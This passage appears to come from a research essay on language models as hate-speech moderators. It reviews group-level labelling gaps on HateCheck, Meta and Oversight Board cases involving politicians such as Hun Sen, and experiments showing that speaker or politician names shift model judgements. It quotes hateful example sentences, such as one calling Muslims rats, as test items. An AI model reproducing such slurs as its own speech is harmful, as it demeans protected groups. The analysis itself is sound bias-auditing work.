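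Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. It lists sex as a protected characteristic, so it should have helped any model that was simply not treating women as a protected group. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition clearly failed to close Hy4's gap. Its effect on DeepSeek is less certain. The confidence interval for the change runs from a reduction of 4.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so the definition may have removed almost all of the gap or none of it.

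The definition may even have given DeepSeek a new justification for not flagging abuse. It covers abuse of a group's members only when the abuse is "for being a part of that group". DeepSeek did not flag the threat against "that woman" because it "does not target her for being a member of a protected group". The text can be read that way, but DeepSeek flagged the same threat against members of the other six groups. The model can therefore cite the policy's wording and still apply a different standard to one group.

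### Hostility to immigrants as policy commentary

The same definition made Hy4 worse on immigrants, raising its excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 passed 13 hateful statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition doesn't list immigrants. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin, which the definition does list, so these are errors by the benchmark's standard. But the decisions arguably fit the definition's literal text, since an immigrant is someone who has moved to a country, whatever country they came from. Meta avoids this ambiguity by naming migrants.

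Without the definition, Hy4 had excused some hostility to immigrants as comment on immigration policy, including the HateCheck sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country." Hy4's label would be right under Meta's standard, but its reason is harder to defend. The sentence is about who may hold office, not who may enter the country, and someone who supports open borders could still say it.

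A policy that protects political criticism should define whether it protects every statement on a political subject or only certain kinds of claim. If any statement about immigration counts as political, a politician can say almost anything about immigrants. If the exception covers only proposals and criticism of government decisions, "Close the border" stays up, but the ordinary test still applies to a claim that immigrants as people ruin a country. The second reading is closer to the purpose of most hate-speech policies, which is to protect people while leaving government policies open to criticism. Some cases remain hard because politicians often justify a proposal by making a claim about the people it affects.

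The swap helps to separate the two readings. If a model doesn't flag the sentence about immigrants in government but flags it for Muslims, its exception depends on the group. That is correct under Meta's standard, which protects the two groups differently, but incorrect under HateCheck's, which protects them equally. An auditor therefore has to choose the policy before deciding whether a difference is a bias. The choice also matters for comparisons between parties. If one party talks mostly about immigration, a lenient reading of that subject will lower its share of flagged statements even when the model's labels don't depend on the speaker.

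Only Hy4 had a clear gap for immigrants, and that gap involved few templates. This shows that a model can make the mistake, but not that models generally do.

### False alarms and the make-up of a test

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap came largely from how the model handles reclaimed slurs, which accounted for 8 of the 13 false alarms and which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On templates shared by all seven groups, the gap fell to 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the apparent gaps in false positives shrank in this way when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. Wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs still silences people who use those words about themselves.

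Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used both kinds of comparison on five commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. They sent more than five million queries in 2024. In one dataset, half of the 400 statements about Jewish people were harmless, but Google's service flagged 385 of them. When the researchers replaced a majority group's name with a minority's in otherwise identical sentences, scores usually rose, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ people. The services often overlooked hatred that named no group. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in a collection of mostly indirect hate speech. (Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, vary the speaker's linguistic identity instead of the target.)

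Hartmann and colleagues found in their audit that the services were generally most accurate on content about women. An earlier version of the audit, *Watching the Watchers* by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, suggested that providers had mostly corrected their bias on this content. This doesn't contradict Wang and Song's finding about women, because the services used the companies' own categories and the audit covered a different range of texts. But a company can't assume that its new system will fail the same group as its old one.

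### What remains of the three views

There is evidence that models can apply a written policy consistently when the statements are plain or the rules are detailed. All four of Wang and Song's models labelled the great majority of templates correctly for every group, and Berlin and Swanda's constitution brought models from different companies into closer agreement. But a high overall score doesn't show that a model treats every group alike, so a company that wants to rely on the policy has to test it group by group, using sentences that are identical except for the group named.

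Hy4's gap for women and the errors that all four models shared are good evidence that a model's own concept of hate speech can persist after it is given a definition. Without a definition, all four mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck cases, whereas about three would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, they labelled abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech. Their shared concept was evidently broader than HateCheck's. But Hy4 also stopped treating immigrants as a protected group because it didn't find them on the definition's list, so the definition did affect its labels. Wang and Song suggest that models follow a definition's omissions more readily than its inclusions, but the evidence for this comes largely from one model and two groups.

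The view that there is no single correct label explains disagreements between systems better than it explains one system's inconsistent labels. Two companies can reasonably differ over a friendly sentence that contains a slur, over immigrants in government, or over whether "woke people" deserve protection. Reasonable disagreement is a much weaker explanation for the label on "Women are just so sickening", because annotators were nearly unanimous about HateCheck's cases and Hy4 labelled the same sentence hateful when it named another group.

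## Should it matter who is speaking?

A tester can also change who said a hateful sentence while keeping the sentence and its target the same. A change in the label is inconsistent only if the policy treats the speaker as irrelevant. Speaker-blind labelling uses only the statement and the text around it, while speaker-aware labelling also considers who made the statement.

### The same words, the same label

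One argument for speaker-blind labelling is equal treatment. A rule against calling Muslims rats exists to protect Muslims, and the insult is the same whether it comes from a neighbour or a minister. A rule that applies to everyone is also easier to follow. Users who see a minister's post stay up will reasonably assume that they can write the same thing, and may then have their own posts removed. Finally, a company that can decide which speakers get special treatment can favour the ones it likes or fears.

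Facebook faced that accusation early. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2016) summarised, some employees wanted to delete posts by Donald Trump's campaign as hate speech, and Mark Zuckerberg overruled them. Others complained that Zuckerberg was bending the rules for Trump, and some reviewers reportedly threatened to quit. Facebook had just announced that it would leave up rule-breaking posts if they were newsworthy. It didn't make clear how it would decide, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Zuckerberg was applying a principle or favouring Trump.

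In 2020 Zuckerberg said Facebook would remove posts that might lead to violence or stop people voting "no matter who says it", as reported in Axios' *Facebook to label newsworthy posts that otherwise break its rules* (2020). But a handful of times a year, the company would leave up other rule-breaking posts that the public had an interest in seeing, often because a politician had written them. Users who shared such a post would see a notice that it might break the rules. Less than three years later, the company decided that a video in which a prime minister threatened to have opponents beaten was newsworthy, and left it up.

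### The speaker as part of the meaning and the harm

That prime minister was Hun Sen, who had governed Cambodia since 1985. In January 2023 he told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat". He also said that he might arrest a "traitor" at midnight. According to the Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), Meta thought that a threat to use the legal system is not by itself a threat of violence. The Board disagreed in this case, because Hun Sen's party controlled the courts and people who had faced legal threats from him had later been physically attacked. A remark like "I'll see you in court", which would be ordinary from a neighbour, can therefore be a threat when the speaker controls the judges.

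The main argument for speaker-aware labelling is that the same words can mean different things, and do different amounts of harm, depending on who says them. Hun Sen's page had about 14 million followers, and his video threatening opponents got around 600,000 views. His supporters also had a record of violence, so his opponents had reason to take the threat seriously. But voters have an interest in knowing that their leader makes such threats.

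The text that people most often cite for this view is the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of recommendations on incitement to hatred that the United Nations published in 2013 after a series of expert workshops. It proposes six things to consider:

1. Context: the social and political situation when the person spoke.
2. Speaker: the person's position or status in society, especially in the eyes of the audience.
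3. Intent: whether the person meant to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
4. Content and form: how provocative and direct the speech was, its style and its arguments.
5. Extent: how public and frequent it was, how many people it reached, and whether they had the means to act on it.
6. Likelihood: whether there was a reasonable probability that it would lead to action against the group, and how soon.

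The Rabat test is for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime, so its threshold is deliberately high. The Rabat plan separates criminal speech from speech that might justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and from speech that is legal but still worrying. Much of what Meta's hate-speech policy prohibits probably belongs in the last category. "Muslims are stupid" violates the policy even if nobody is likely to act on it, so a labeller who used the test in place of the policy would miss many violations. The test also assigns no weights to its six factors, so two labellers could agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions.

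The Oversight Board first asks whether a post breaks Meta's rules. It mostly uses Rabat's six factors at the next step, to decide whether removing the post is necessary and proportionate. The speaker's status matters mainly at this second step, although Hun Sen's threat of legal action shows that it can matter at the first.

### Meta's rules for politicians and other public figures

Two of Meta's policies are relevant to this question. The first, the newsworthiness allowance, lets a rule-breaking post stay up if the public interest in seeing it outweighs the risk of harm (*Our approach to newsworthy content*). Meta considers, for example, whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether the post is about politics, and whether the press is free. Anyone's post can qualify. The speaker "may factor into the balancing test", but Meta doesn't presume that something is newsworthy because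 a politician said it.

Meta recorded 44 of these allowances between June 2024 and June 2025, and 20 of them (45%) were for politicians. Two years earlier, 9 out of 69 (13%) were for politicians. We can't tell from these figures whether Meta has become more lenient towards politicians, because Meta doesn't publish how many requests it considered and refused. The number of posts affected is also unknown, because six of the 44 were "scaled" allowances, which can cover a phrase wherever it appears.

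The second policy, Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023), can make penalties harsher. It applies to state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers, and people who get substantial news coverage. Meta reasons that these people may do more harm because they have more influence. If they break the rules in a way that incites or celebrates violence during unrest, Meta can stop them posting for one month to two years, instead of the usual 1 to 30 days. In July 2024 Meta added periodic reviews of the accounts under this policy, so that users could hear from political candidates.

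The Dangerous Speech Project, in *Meta Reinstates Trump’s Facebook Account, Implements New ‘Civil Unrest’ Protocol*, supports holding public figures who have broken the rules before to a higher standard, but objects that Meta's policy doesn't apply until unrest or violence has begun. A leader whose posts help start a riot would presumably get only the ordinary penalty for them.

### Office as a reason to keep a post and to remove it

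The reviews of Hun Sen's video show how much people can disagree about the same speech. Meta's automated systems closed the first user reports without human review. Two human reviewers then found no violation. Meta's policy experts found that the video broke the rule on violence, but they kept it up as newsworthy. They argued that a leader's speech in an election year is of high public interest, that the threats took up only a few minutes of the 101-minute speech, and that Cambodians needed to know about them because local media hadn't reported them. The Oversight Board agreed that the video broke the rule but ordered Meta to remove it.

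Both sides based their arguments on Hun Sen's position as prime minister. The Board accepted that his position increased both the public interest in his remarks and the risk of harm. A labeller who knows only that the speaker is a prime minister therefore can't tell whether to be more lenient or stricter.

Hun Sen's government had shut down almost all independent traditional media, and Meta had counted the lack of press coverage as a reason to leave the video up. The Board also noticed that this reasoning creates a perverse incentive, because a leader who silences more journalists gets more freedom to threaten people on Facebook. The Board answered that journalists can report a threat even if the leader's own page doesn't carry it. This works well in a country with a free press but is less convincing in Cambodia, where by the Board's own account the media were often too frightened to cover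 such speeches.

Meta agreed to remove the video, according to its *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister*. The Board had also recommended excluding direct incitement from the newsworthiness allowance. Meta was still considering this when it rejected another of the recommendations, according to RFA's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*. Meta's public description of the allowance still has no such exclusion, only the general statement that Meta removes newsworthy content that presents a risk of harm.

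The Oversight Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023) is weaker support for speaker-aware labelling than its title suggests. A Facebook user posted a video of a general urging people to go to Brazil's Congress and Supreme Court after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidential election. Text in the video told viewers to "storm" the seat of government. Seven reviewers passed it, and five days after the post appeared, rioters broke into those buildings. Meta later removed the video and decided it wasn't newsworthy. The Board called the general prominent, but it listed intent, content, reach and the likelihood of harm as the factors justifying removal. It's also unclear who counts as the speaker, because the general made the speech but an ordinary user posted it under a caption calling for people to "besiege" Congress.

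Other decisions protect political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which mainly tests whether language models will criticise governments, lists several, including decisions on a video criticising Colombia's president, an Iranian slogan meaning "down with Khamenei", and a post expressing dislike of Japan's prime minister. The politician was the target in these cases, but the Board has also protected politicians as speakers. When a Pakistani politician used provocative language about public officials, including himself, the Board let the speech stay up and called protecting such speech before an election "fundamental".

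The decisions that depended on a leader's power were about Meta's rules on violence. In the hate-speech cases, what the politician said seems to have mattered more than the office they held. The French politician Éric Zemmour said in a video interview that "Africa is colonizing Europe, and specifically France", according to Meta's *Politician's Comments on Demographic Changes* (2023). In its decision of the same name, the Oversight Board found no violation because the video didn't directly attack people based on a protected characteristic.

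A Polish post had the opposite outcome in the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). The page that posted it described itself as the official page of Poland's far-right coalition party, according to the Board's *New Cases to Assess Content Sharing Critical Views of Immigration in Europe*. A majority of the Board thought the post contained a racial slur and should come down, even though it was published ahead of a European election. A minority found no violation. There is therefore much less precedent for letting a speaker's office affect a hate-speech label than a decision about threats.

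### One sentence in four cases

The invented sentence "Muslims are rats, and we should drive them out" breaks Meta's standard twice, by comparing people to rats and by calling for their exclusion.

| Case | Does it break the hate-speech rule? | What the platform might do |
|---|---|---|
| A private user posts it | Yes | Remove it |
| A head of government posts it | Yes | Remove it, or keep it with a notice |
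| A journalist quotes it in a report | No | Keep it |
| Someone says it about a politician: "The prime minister is a rat, and we should drive her out" | No | Keep it, unless it breaks another rule |

The first two posts are identical, and the ban on these attacks applies no matter who makes them, so they should get the same label. The head of government's post may do more harm, because the speaker commands the police and can drive people out. But voters also learn something important about their leader from it. If mobs are already attacking Muslims, it would be very hard to justify keeping the post up. In a calmer country, the case for keeping it up is stronger, although news reports could inform voters just as well.

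The journalist's post gets a different label because Meta's exception covers anyone who repeats hateful words to condemn or report them. A private user who quotes the sentence to criticise it is equally protected, and a journalist who posts it as a personal opinion is not. A labeller that doesn't know who is speaking can apply this exception from the surrounding text.

In the fourth case the politician is the target. Being prime minister isn't a protected characteristic, so calling the prime minister a rat doesn't break the hate-speech rule, although "drive her out" might break the rule on threats if it implied violence. But politicians are still protected as members of other groups. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed that Meta was right to remove a post that aimed an anti-gay slur at prominent politicians. The post broke the Hateful Conduct policy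 just as it would have if the targets had been private citizens.

### The label and the action

Much of the argument about speakers combines the question of which label a post should get with the question of what action the platform should take. A platform can remove a post, leave it up, put a warning screen over it, show it to fewer people or restrict the account.

Meta's treatment of a post doesn't always match whether the post breaks its rules. Hun Sen's video broke the rule, but Meta kept it up for months. After removing it, Meta declined to suspend his account because the situation didn't meet its criteria for a crisis, according to VOA's *Meta’s Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as ‘Failure’ to Deter Violence*. When a public figure returns from a suspension for inciting unrest, Meta may also keep posts that contribute to the same risk out of people's feeds, even if they comply with its standards.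 Researchers therefore can't assume that a post complies with the rules because it is still online, especially if a politician posted it.

Separating the label from the action settles much of the disagreement over hate speech. A head of government and a private user can get the same label, as supporters of equal treatment want, even if the platform acts differently on their posts, as supporters of speaker-aware moderation want. A speaker's office can also affect how soon someone reviews a post without affecting the label. The Board recommended that Meta prioritize human review of possible threats by heads of state and senior ministers, which would have helped with Hun Sen's video.

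Favouritism is still possible, but it is easier to see in what a company does with a post than in how it labels the post. If a company labels a president's post as a violation and leaves it up anyway, people can ask it to explain the exception. There may be no record of an exception if the company instead labels the post as permitted because of who wrote it. Even people who think leaders deserve special treatment therefore have a good reason to keep hate-speech labels speaker-blind by default.

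Some of the disagreement remains because the speaker sometimes determines whether a rule applies. Reclaimed slurs are one example. Rules against incitement are another, because they often depend on how likely violence is, which depends partly on who is calling for it. For rules like these, a policy has to specify which facts about the speaker matter, and the labeller needs those facts.

The distinction also affects how people should word prompts. The answer to "Does this post break the policy?" is a label, while the answer to "Should the platform remove this post?" is a decision about action. If a model is more lenient towards a president under the second wording, its answers may reflect the public interest in a president's words, even if the policy in the prompt doesn't mention that interest.

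### What a name adds

When a tester puts a politician's name above a statement, the name may give the model information about the person's office, likely audience size, party and reputation. Office and audience can be relevant under a policy, and both appear in the Rabat test and in Meta's definition of a public figure. Party and reputation are not part of either, and a policy that gave one party's members more freedom to insult Muslims would defeat its own purpose.

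Reputation is different from a record of past conduct. Meta considers a public figure's earlier violations when it sets a penalty, and the Board considered Hun Sen's history when it judged how credible his threats were. Neither practice justifies labelling "Muslims are rats" differently because the speaker is widely admired or disliked.

Replacing a private user with a president changes the speaker's office, audience and party together, so a changed label could reflect a legitimate concern about office or an illegitimate one about party. Replacing a senator with one from the opposing party who has a similar following keeps office and audience roughly constant. If the label on an identical hateful sentence still changes, concern about the speaker's power or reach can't easily explain it.

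## What a politician's name does to the judgement of identical words

The most direct test would put a written hate-speech policy in the prompt, show a model the same statement under the names of two politicians from opposing parties in turn, and count how often the label changes. A search found no such experiment as of December 2026, though one may exist. Researchers have published studies that cover parts of this test. Some use politicians' names or party labels but ask about sentiment, political position or offensiveness. Others ask for a hate-speech label but vary the speaker's ethnicity or race. None measures how often a politician's name changes whether a model decides that a statement breaks a rule, so any conclusion about that from these studies is an extrapolation.

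### Names inside news sentences

The largest experiments are also the least direct, because the politician is the person described, not the speaker. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news coverage. Seven models classified the sentiment towards the named person in six languages. A sentence that credits someone with helping to solve a conflict despite limited means is positive whoever is named, so a model should classify it the same way for every name.

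No model managed this in any language. The researchers measured the variation with entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels vary more. If a sentence is labelled positive for 90% of names and neutral for 10%, its entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47. Models tended to be more positive about left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negative about right-wing and far-right ones.

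Two of the three researchers and a new colleague then ran a much bigger audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026). They tested 16 open models in three languages with the names of 984 politicians, as well as countries and companies, and collected 1.9 billion data points. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task. In one sentence, financial disclosures reveal that X had undisclosed business ties, so the right label is "conflict of interest" whoever X is.

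To calculate a politician's bias score, they began with the probability that a model gives to each possible label. Each label has a weight, w, which is higher for more favourable labels. The raw score for one sentence and one name is the weighted average:

s = Σ w_l × P(l | sentence, name)

Suppose there are two labels, "misconduct" with a weight of −1 and "no misconduct" with a weight of +1. If the model gives "misconduct" a 90% probability for one politician, s is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. The researchers then compared this with the scores of all the politicians in the same sentence, which have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

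δ = (s − μ) / σ

If the mean is −0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.05, δ is +2, so this politician gets unusually favourable treatment. The politician's overall score is δ averaged over the sentences in each task, and then over the four tasks.

Right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052, while left-wing, centre-left and centrist ones averaged +0.040. Individual politicians differed far more. Donald Trump scored −0.87 and Marine Le Pen −0.52, compared with +0.37 for Joe Biden and +0.55 for Jacinda Ardern. The gap also depended on the question. Far-right politicians averaged −0.131 when the models judged the intent behind a policy, with labels such as "populism", but +0.017 when they judged leadership. Bias on one question therefore does not reliably predict bias on another, and none of the questions was about hate speech.

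Larger models had stronger biases. Ignoring the sign, their scores averaged 0.105, compared with 0.076 for smaller models. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, reportedly reduced this average from 0.432 to 0.346, about a fifth. The paper gives the same two figures for the variation between languages, so one of the two results may be a copying error. Instruction tuning did not change which politicians the models favoured.

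These scores can't be converted into a flip rate. In the invented example, the politician has a very high score of +2, but the model would still choose "misconduct" for that politician and for almost everyone else. The score measures shifts in probability, and dividing by σ makes small shifts look large if the model treats most names alike. Many of these shifts might not affect a moderation system that uses only the final label, but they would be more likely to affect one that compares the probability with a threshold.

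### One text and ten declared authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the stated author instead of the person described. They had four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, write a total of 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, once under each of ten attributions: no author, "a person", a person from each of France, China and the United States, an unnamed language model, and each of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

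When the prompt gave no author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and evaluator. Agreement here means approval of the text, not matching verdicts, so the models approved of nearly everything the others had written.

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models compared with naming no author. The drop was largest, at 6.2 points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, which was developed by a Chinese company. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5, which was not statistically significant. But on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements when they were attributed to a Chinese person, and slightly less when they were attributed to an American.

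In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek apparently based the 0% rating on whether the author should be making the argument rather than on the argument itself.

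The experiment is limited as evidence about moderation because agreeing with an opinion is a much looser task than applying a rule, and because it tested the effect of nationality, not political party. But it shows that a detail as brief as "from China" can reverse a model's judgement. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests asking a model to judge a text twice, with and without the source.

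### Party labels on Austrian manifestos

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested the effect of party labels by repeating, with language models, an earlier experiment on people. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had taken 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos and removed anything that identified the party. Ten human coders decided whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Some statements had no party label, and others had a randomly chosen one. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for..." or "We Social Democrats stand for...".

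Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Each model saw all 200 statements in all five versions, ten times over. Their published coefficients imply roughly these shares of labels:

| Party named in the statement | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 33% |
| Greens (left) | 56% | 22% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 49% | 27% |
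| People's Party (centre-right) | 40% | 35% |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 26% | 50% |

The name of the far-right party raised the share of negative labels by about 17 percentage points for otherwise identical statements. The human coders reacted in the same direction to the Greens and the Freedom Party, but showed no clear reaction to the two centre parties. Both centre parties' names also affected the models' labels, but the effect of the People's Party name was only about two points and was statistically significant only in the analyses that accounted for differences between individual statements.

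Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels influence models more than people. In the comparable analyses, for a statement of average tone, the Green label raised the chance of a positive rating by 46 percentage points for the models, from about 14% to 60%, and by 22 points for the human coders. Across all 200 statements, the models' average increase was only 14 points. The models' consistency may also exaggerate the comparison. If a model nearly always repeats its rating, a small influence can switch that rating almost completely, whereas people's ratings vary for many other reasons.

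The models were very consistent across repeated runs, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 in most cases and close to 1 for the Llama models. But GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was 0.68 on statements bearing the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on those bearing the Freedom Party's. A researcher who checked only repeated runs would have missed this difference and thought the labels were reliable.

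All four models date from 2023 or 2024. The instructions asked about a position on immigration, and a negative position doesn't by itself break a rule like Meta's. So a model could be much more likely to call a Freedom Party statement anti-immigration without being more likely to call it hateful.

### Three Spanish leaders and the same posts

For *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), Yeste, Greco and colleagues collected 1,075 posts from X ahead of Spain's general election in November 2026. The posts were by Pedro Sánchez of the governing Socialists, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right People's Party and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox, and covered the economy, household costs, immigration and corruption. The researchers replaced the names of the leaders and their parties with placeholders, then showed each post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's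 name.

The judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, playing 791 invented people whose profiles described their lives and values. For each post, 300 of these personas gave a stance, which the researchers coded as +1 for support, 0 for neutral and −1 for rejection. They also rated the post from 1 to 5 on qualities such as legitimacy and offensiveness. The name effect is the stance with a name minus the same persona's stance on the same post without one. In a separate request, each persona had placed itself on a scale from left to right, which allows a comparison by political side:

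| Personas | Sánchez's name | Feijóo's name | Abascal's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Centre | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| All | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

Every name lowered support, and Abascal's lowered it about twice as much as the others did. Between 65% and 70% of responses stayed the same. With Abascal's name, 25.0% of responses became less supportive and 10.4% became more supportive. On immigration, the topic closest to hate speech, his name lowered the average stance by 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the type of persona, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for Sánchez's and 0.03 for Feijóo's.

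All three names also raised perceived offensiveness on all four topics, by between almost zero and 0.43 points on the five-point scale. Perceived offensiveness is the closest measure to a hate-speech label in the experiments with politicians' names, but it is not a close match, because most offensive posts about corruption or energy prices don't attack anyone for a protected characteristic.

The content of the leaders' posts made more difference than the name attached to them. Without a name, Sánchez's own posts had an average stance of 0.47, Feijóo's 0.28 and Abascal's −0.35. The gap of 0.82 between Sánchez and Abascal is far larger than any of the name effects. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about a fifth of that gap comes from the choice of topics. About half of Abascal's posts concerned corruption, compared with one in twenty of Sánchez's, and posts about corruption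 generally scored lower. The model may also have recognised some of Abascal's posts without his name. Even so, differences between two politicians' totals will mostly reflect what they said.

The experiment probably overstates how much a name would affect moderation. The system prompt instructed the model to use the displayed speaker "as part of the experimental context", whereas a hate-speech policy would normally give it no reason to consider the speaker. The personas also add their own political leanings. Civelli and colleagues had already found that personas can change a model's labels on attacks against political groups even when no speaker is named. Yeste and colleagues used only one model and plan to repeat the test with two more.

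They also had no version with an unknown person's name. Support fell under all three names, but it might have fallen under any name, because a signed statement looks more partisan than an anonymous one. This can't explain the differences between the leaders, since each post appeared under all three names. The extra penalty for Abascal is therefore better evidence than the overall drop that the politician's identity affected support.

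### Speakers in hate-speech experiments

Malik and colleagues asked four models from 2023 and 2024 for hate-speech labels on 3,000 sentences from online forums, 600 of which were hateful. They placed a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before each sentence, using five ethnicities, and included no policy or definition in the prompt. The phrase changed about 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels, 3 to 4% of Llama 3 70B's, 10 to 13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and 12 to 24% of the small Llama 3 8B's.

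GPT-4 Turbo changed so few of its labels, 2%, that the speaker's identity may not have caused the changes. The temperature was zero, but the models in *The Coin Flip Judge* changed more than 2% of their verdicts between identical runs at that setting. GPT-4 Turbo's rate also hardly depended on which ethnicity the phrase mentioned. Adding "The Indian person said" also turns a post into a quotation, and a quoted insult can deserve a different label. The evidence that identity affects labels is stronger for Llama 3 8B, which changed 24% of its labels for an African American speaker but under 13% for a British one.

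The researchers also had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence in a dialect to signal ethnicity. This changed 8 to 11% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels, but the words were no longer identical. In one example, the "British" version turned a wish to shoot some children into a suggestion that a good bashing would sort them out. The label changed from hateful to not hateful, which may well be because the threat was milder.

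*Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) comes closest to platform moderation, because the models had a written hate-speech policy. They judged simulated social media posts that varied in the slurs they contained, the user's demographics and other features, and Davidson compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. Larger, more advanced models used context much as people did, but biases related to demographics and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. An earlier version of the research, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o took the user's race into account when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy.

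That may be correct for reclaimed slurs. The experiment shows that information about the speaker can affect labels even when a policy is in the prompt, but it does not show that a politician's party would affect them. Davidson also found that prompting could make the models more sensitive to context but could not remove that sensitivity. So if a platform wants labels that don't depend on the speaker, leaving the name out of the input is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

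*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025) offers a hint that speaker information matters less when a model only has to decide whether a post breaks the rule. In the study, models compared pairs of posts. When both posts were equally offensive, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning typically identified both as violations before turning to other factors, in some cases using the user's identity as a tie-breaker. A moderation system that judges one post at a time has no tie to break, although it may still have borderline cases.

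### Reputation, meaning or mismatch

A name could affect a model's judgement because the model has learned the reputation attached to it. If news articles and websites often mention a far-right party alongside discrimination, a model may associate the party's name with discrimination regardless of what the statement says. Vallejo Vera and Driggers propose this explanation for the Austrian results, but note that nobody outside the companies that develop the models can check the training data.

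The other experiments give some support to the explanation based on reputation. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the politicians in their news sentences with fictional people of the same sex, age and country, the models' labels varied less. Some variation remained, so reputation does not explain all of it. Larger models, which presumably know more about politicians, had stronger biases in both of the group's experiments.

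If the model in the Spanish experiment is relying on the leaders' reputations, those reputations are partly out of date. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas ranked the three leaders in the same order as real Spaniards with those views in every monthly survey up to June 2024, the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Since January 2025, the right-wing personas' order has matched that of right-wing Spaniards in only 4 of 20 surveys, because those Spaniards have moved towards Abascal. But ranking three well-known leaders is an easy test, so the earlier matches are only weak evidence that the model represents voters accurately.

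A more charitable explanation is that the name helps the model interpret the statement. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean faster visas or more deportations, and an Austrian voter would guess differently depending on whether the Greens or the Freedom Party said it. Human coders also seem to have used the party's name this way. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that doing so can make a model's labels more accurate, provided that its assumptions about the party are correct.

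The same could happen under a hate-speech policy. The label of the post about "the migrants this government keeps letting in" depends on whether the writer means all migrants or only some. If the writer is a politician who regularly says that all migrants are criminals, that is evidence of what the post means, though a politician's party alone is much weaker evidence. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that a definition should specify whether the speaker matters, and notes that the Netherlands gives politicians more latitude for statements that contribute to political debate. If the policy doesn't specify whether the speaker matters, a model that uses the name to interpret a post is applying a rule that the policy doesn't contain.

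This explanation doesn't work for statements with only one plausible meaning, such as "Muslims are rats", because there is nothing for a name to clarify. Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write sentences whose text alone was meant to determine the label, yet the names still shifted the probabilities. If the sentences were as clear as intended, reputation explains those results better.

A name can also clash with the text, as with the Chinese supporter of Taiwanese independence. In the Spanish experiment, one of Feijóo's posts accused Sánchez of boasting about job creation while Spain lagged behind the rest of the European Union, and the personas judged it under Sánchez's name a quarter of the time. Yeste and colleagues used a list of keywords to find such mismatches, and found that 46% of the posts were implausible under at least one name. The average penalty for implausible names was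 0.15 with one type of persona and 0.23 with the other, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the true author's name.

A mismatch between a post and the name on it may account for some of the effect, but correctly attributed posts also lost support. The comparison is imperfect because the implausible attributions involve different posts. The model also judged posts in batches of ten that all carried the same name, so a correctly attributed post may have appeared next to several that its author could not have written.

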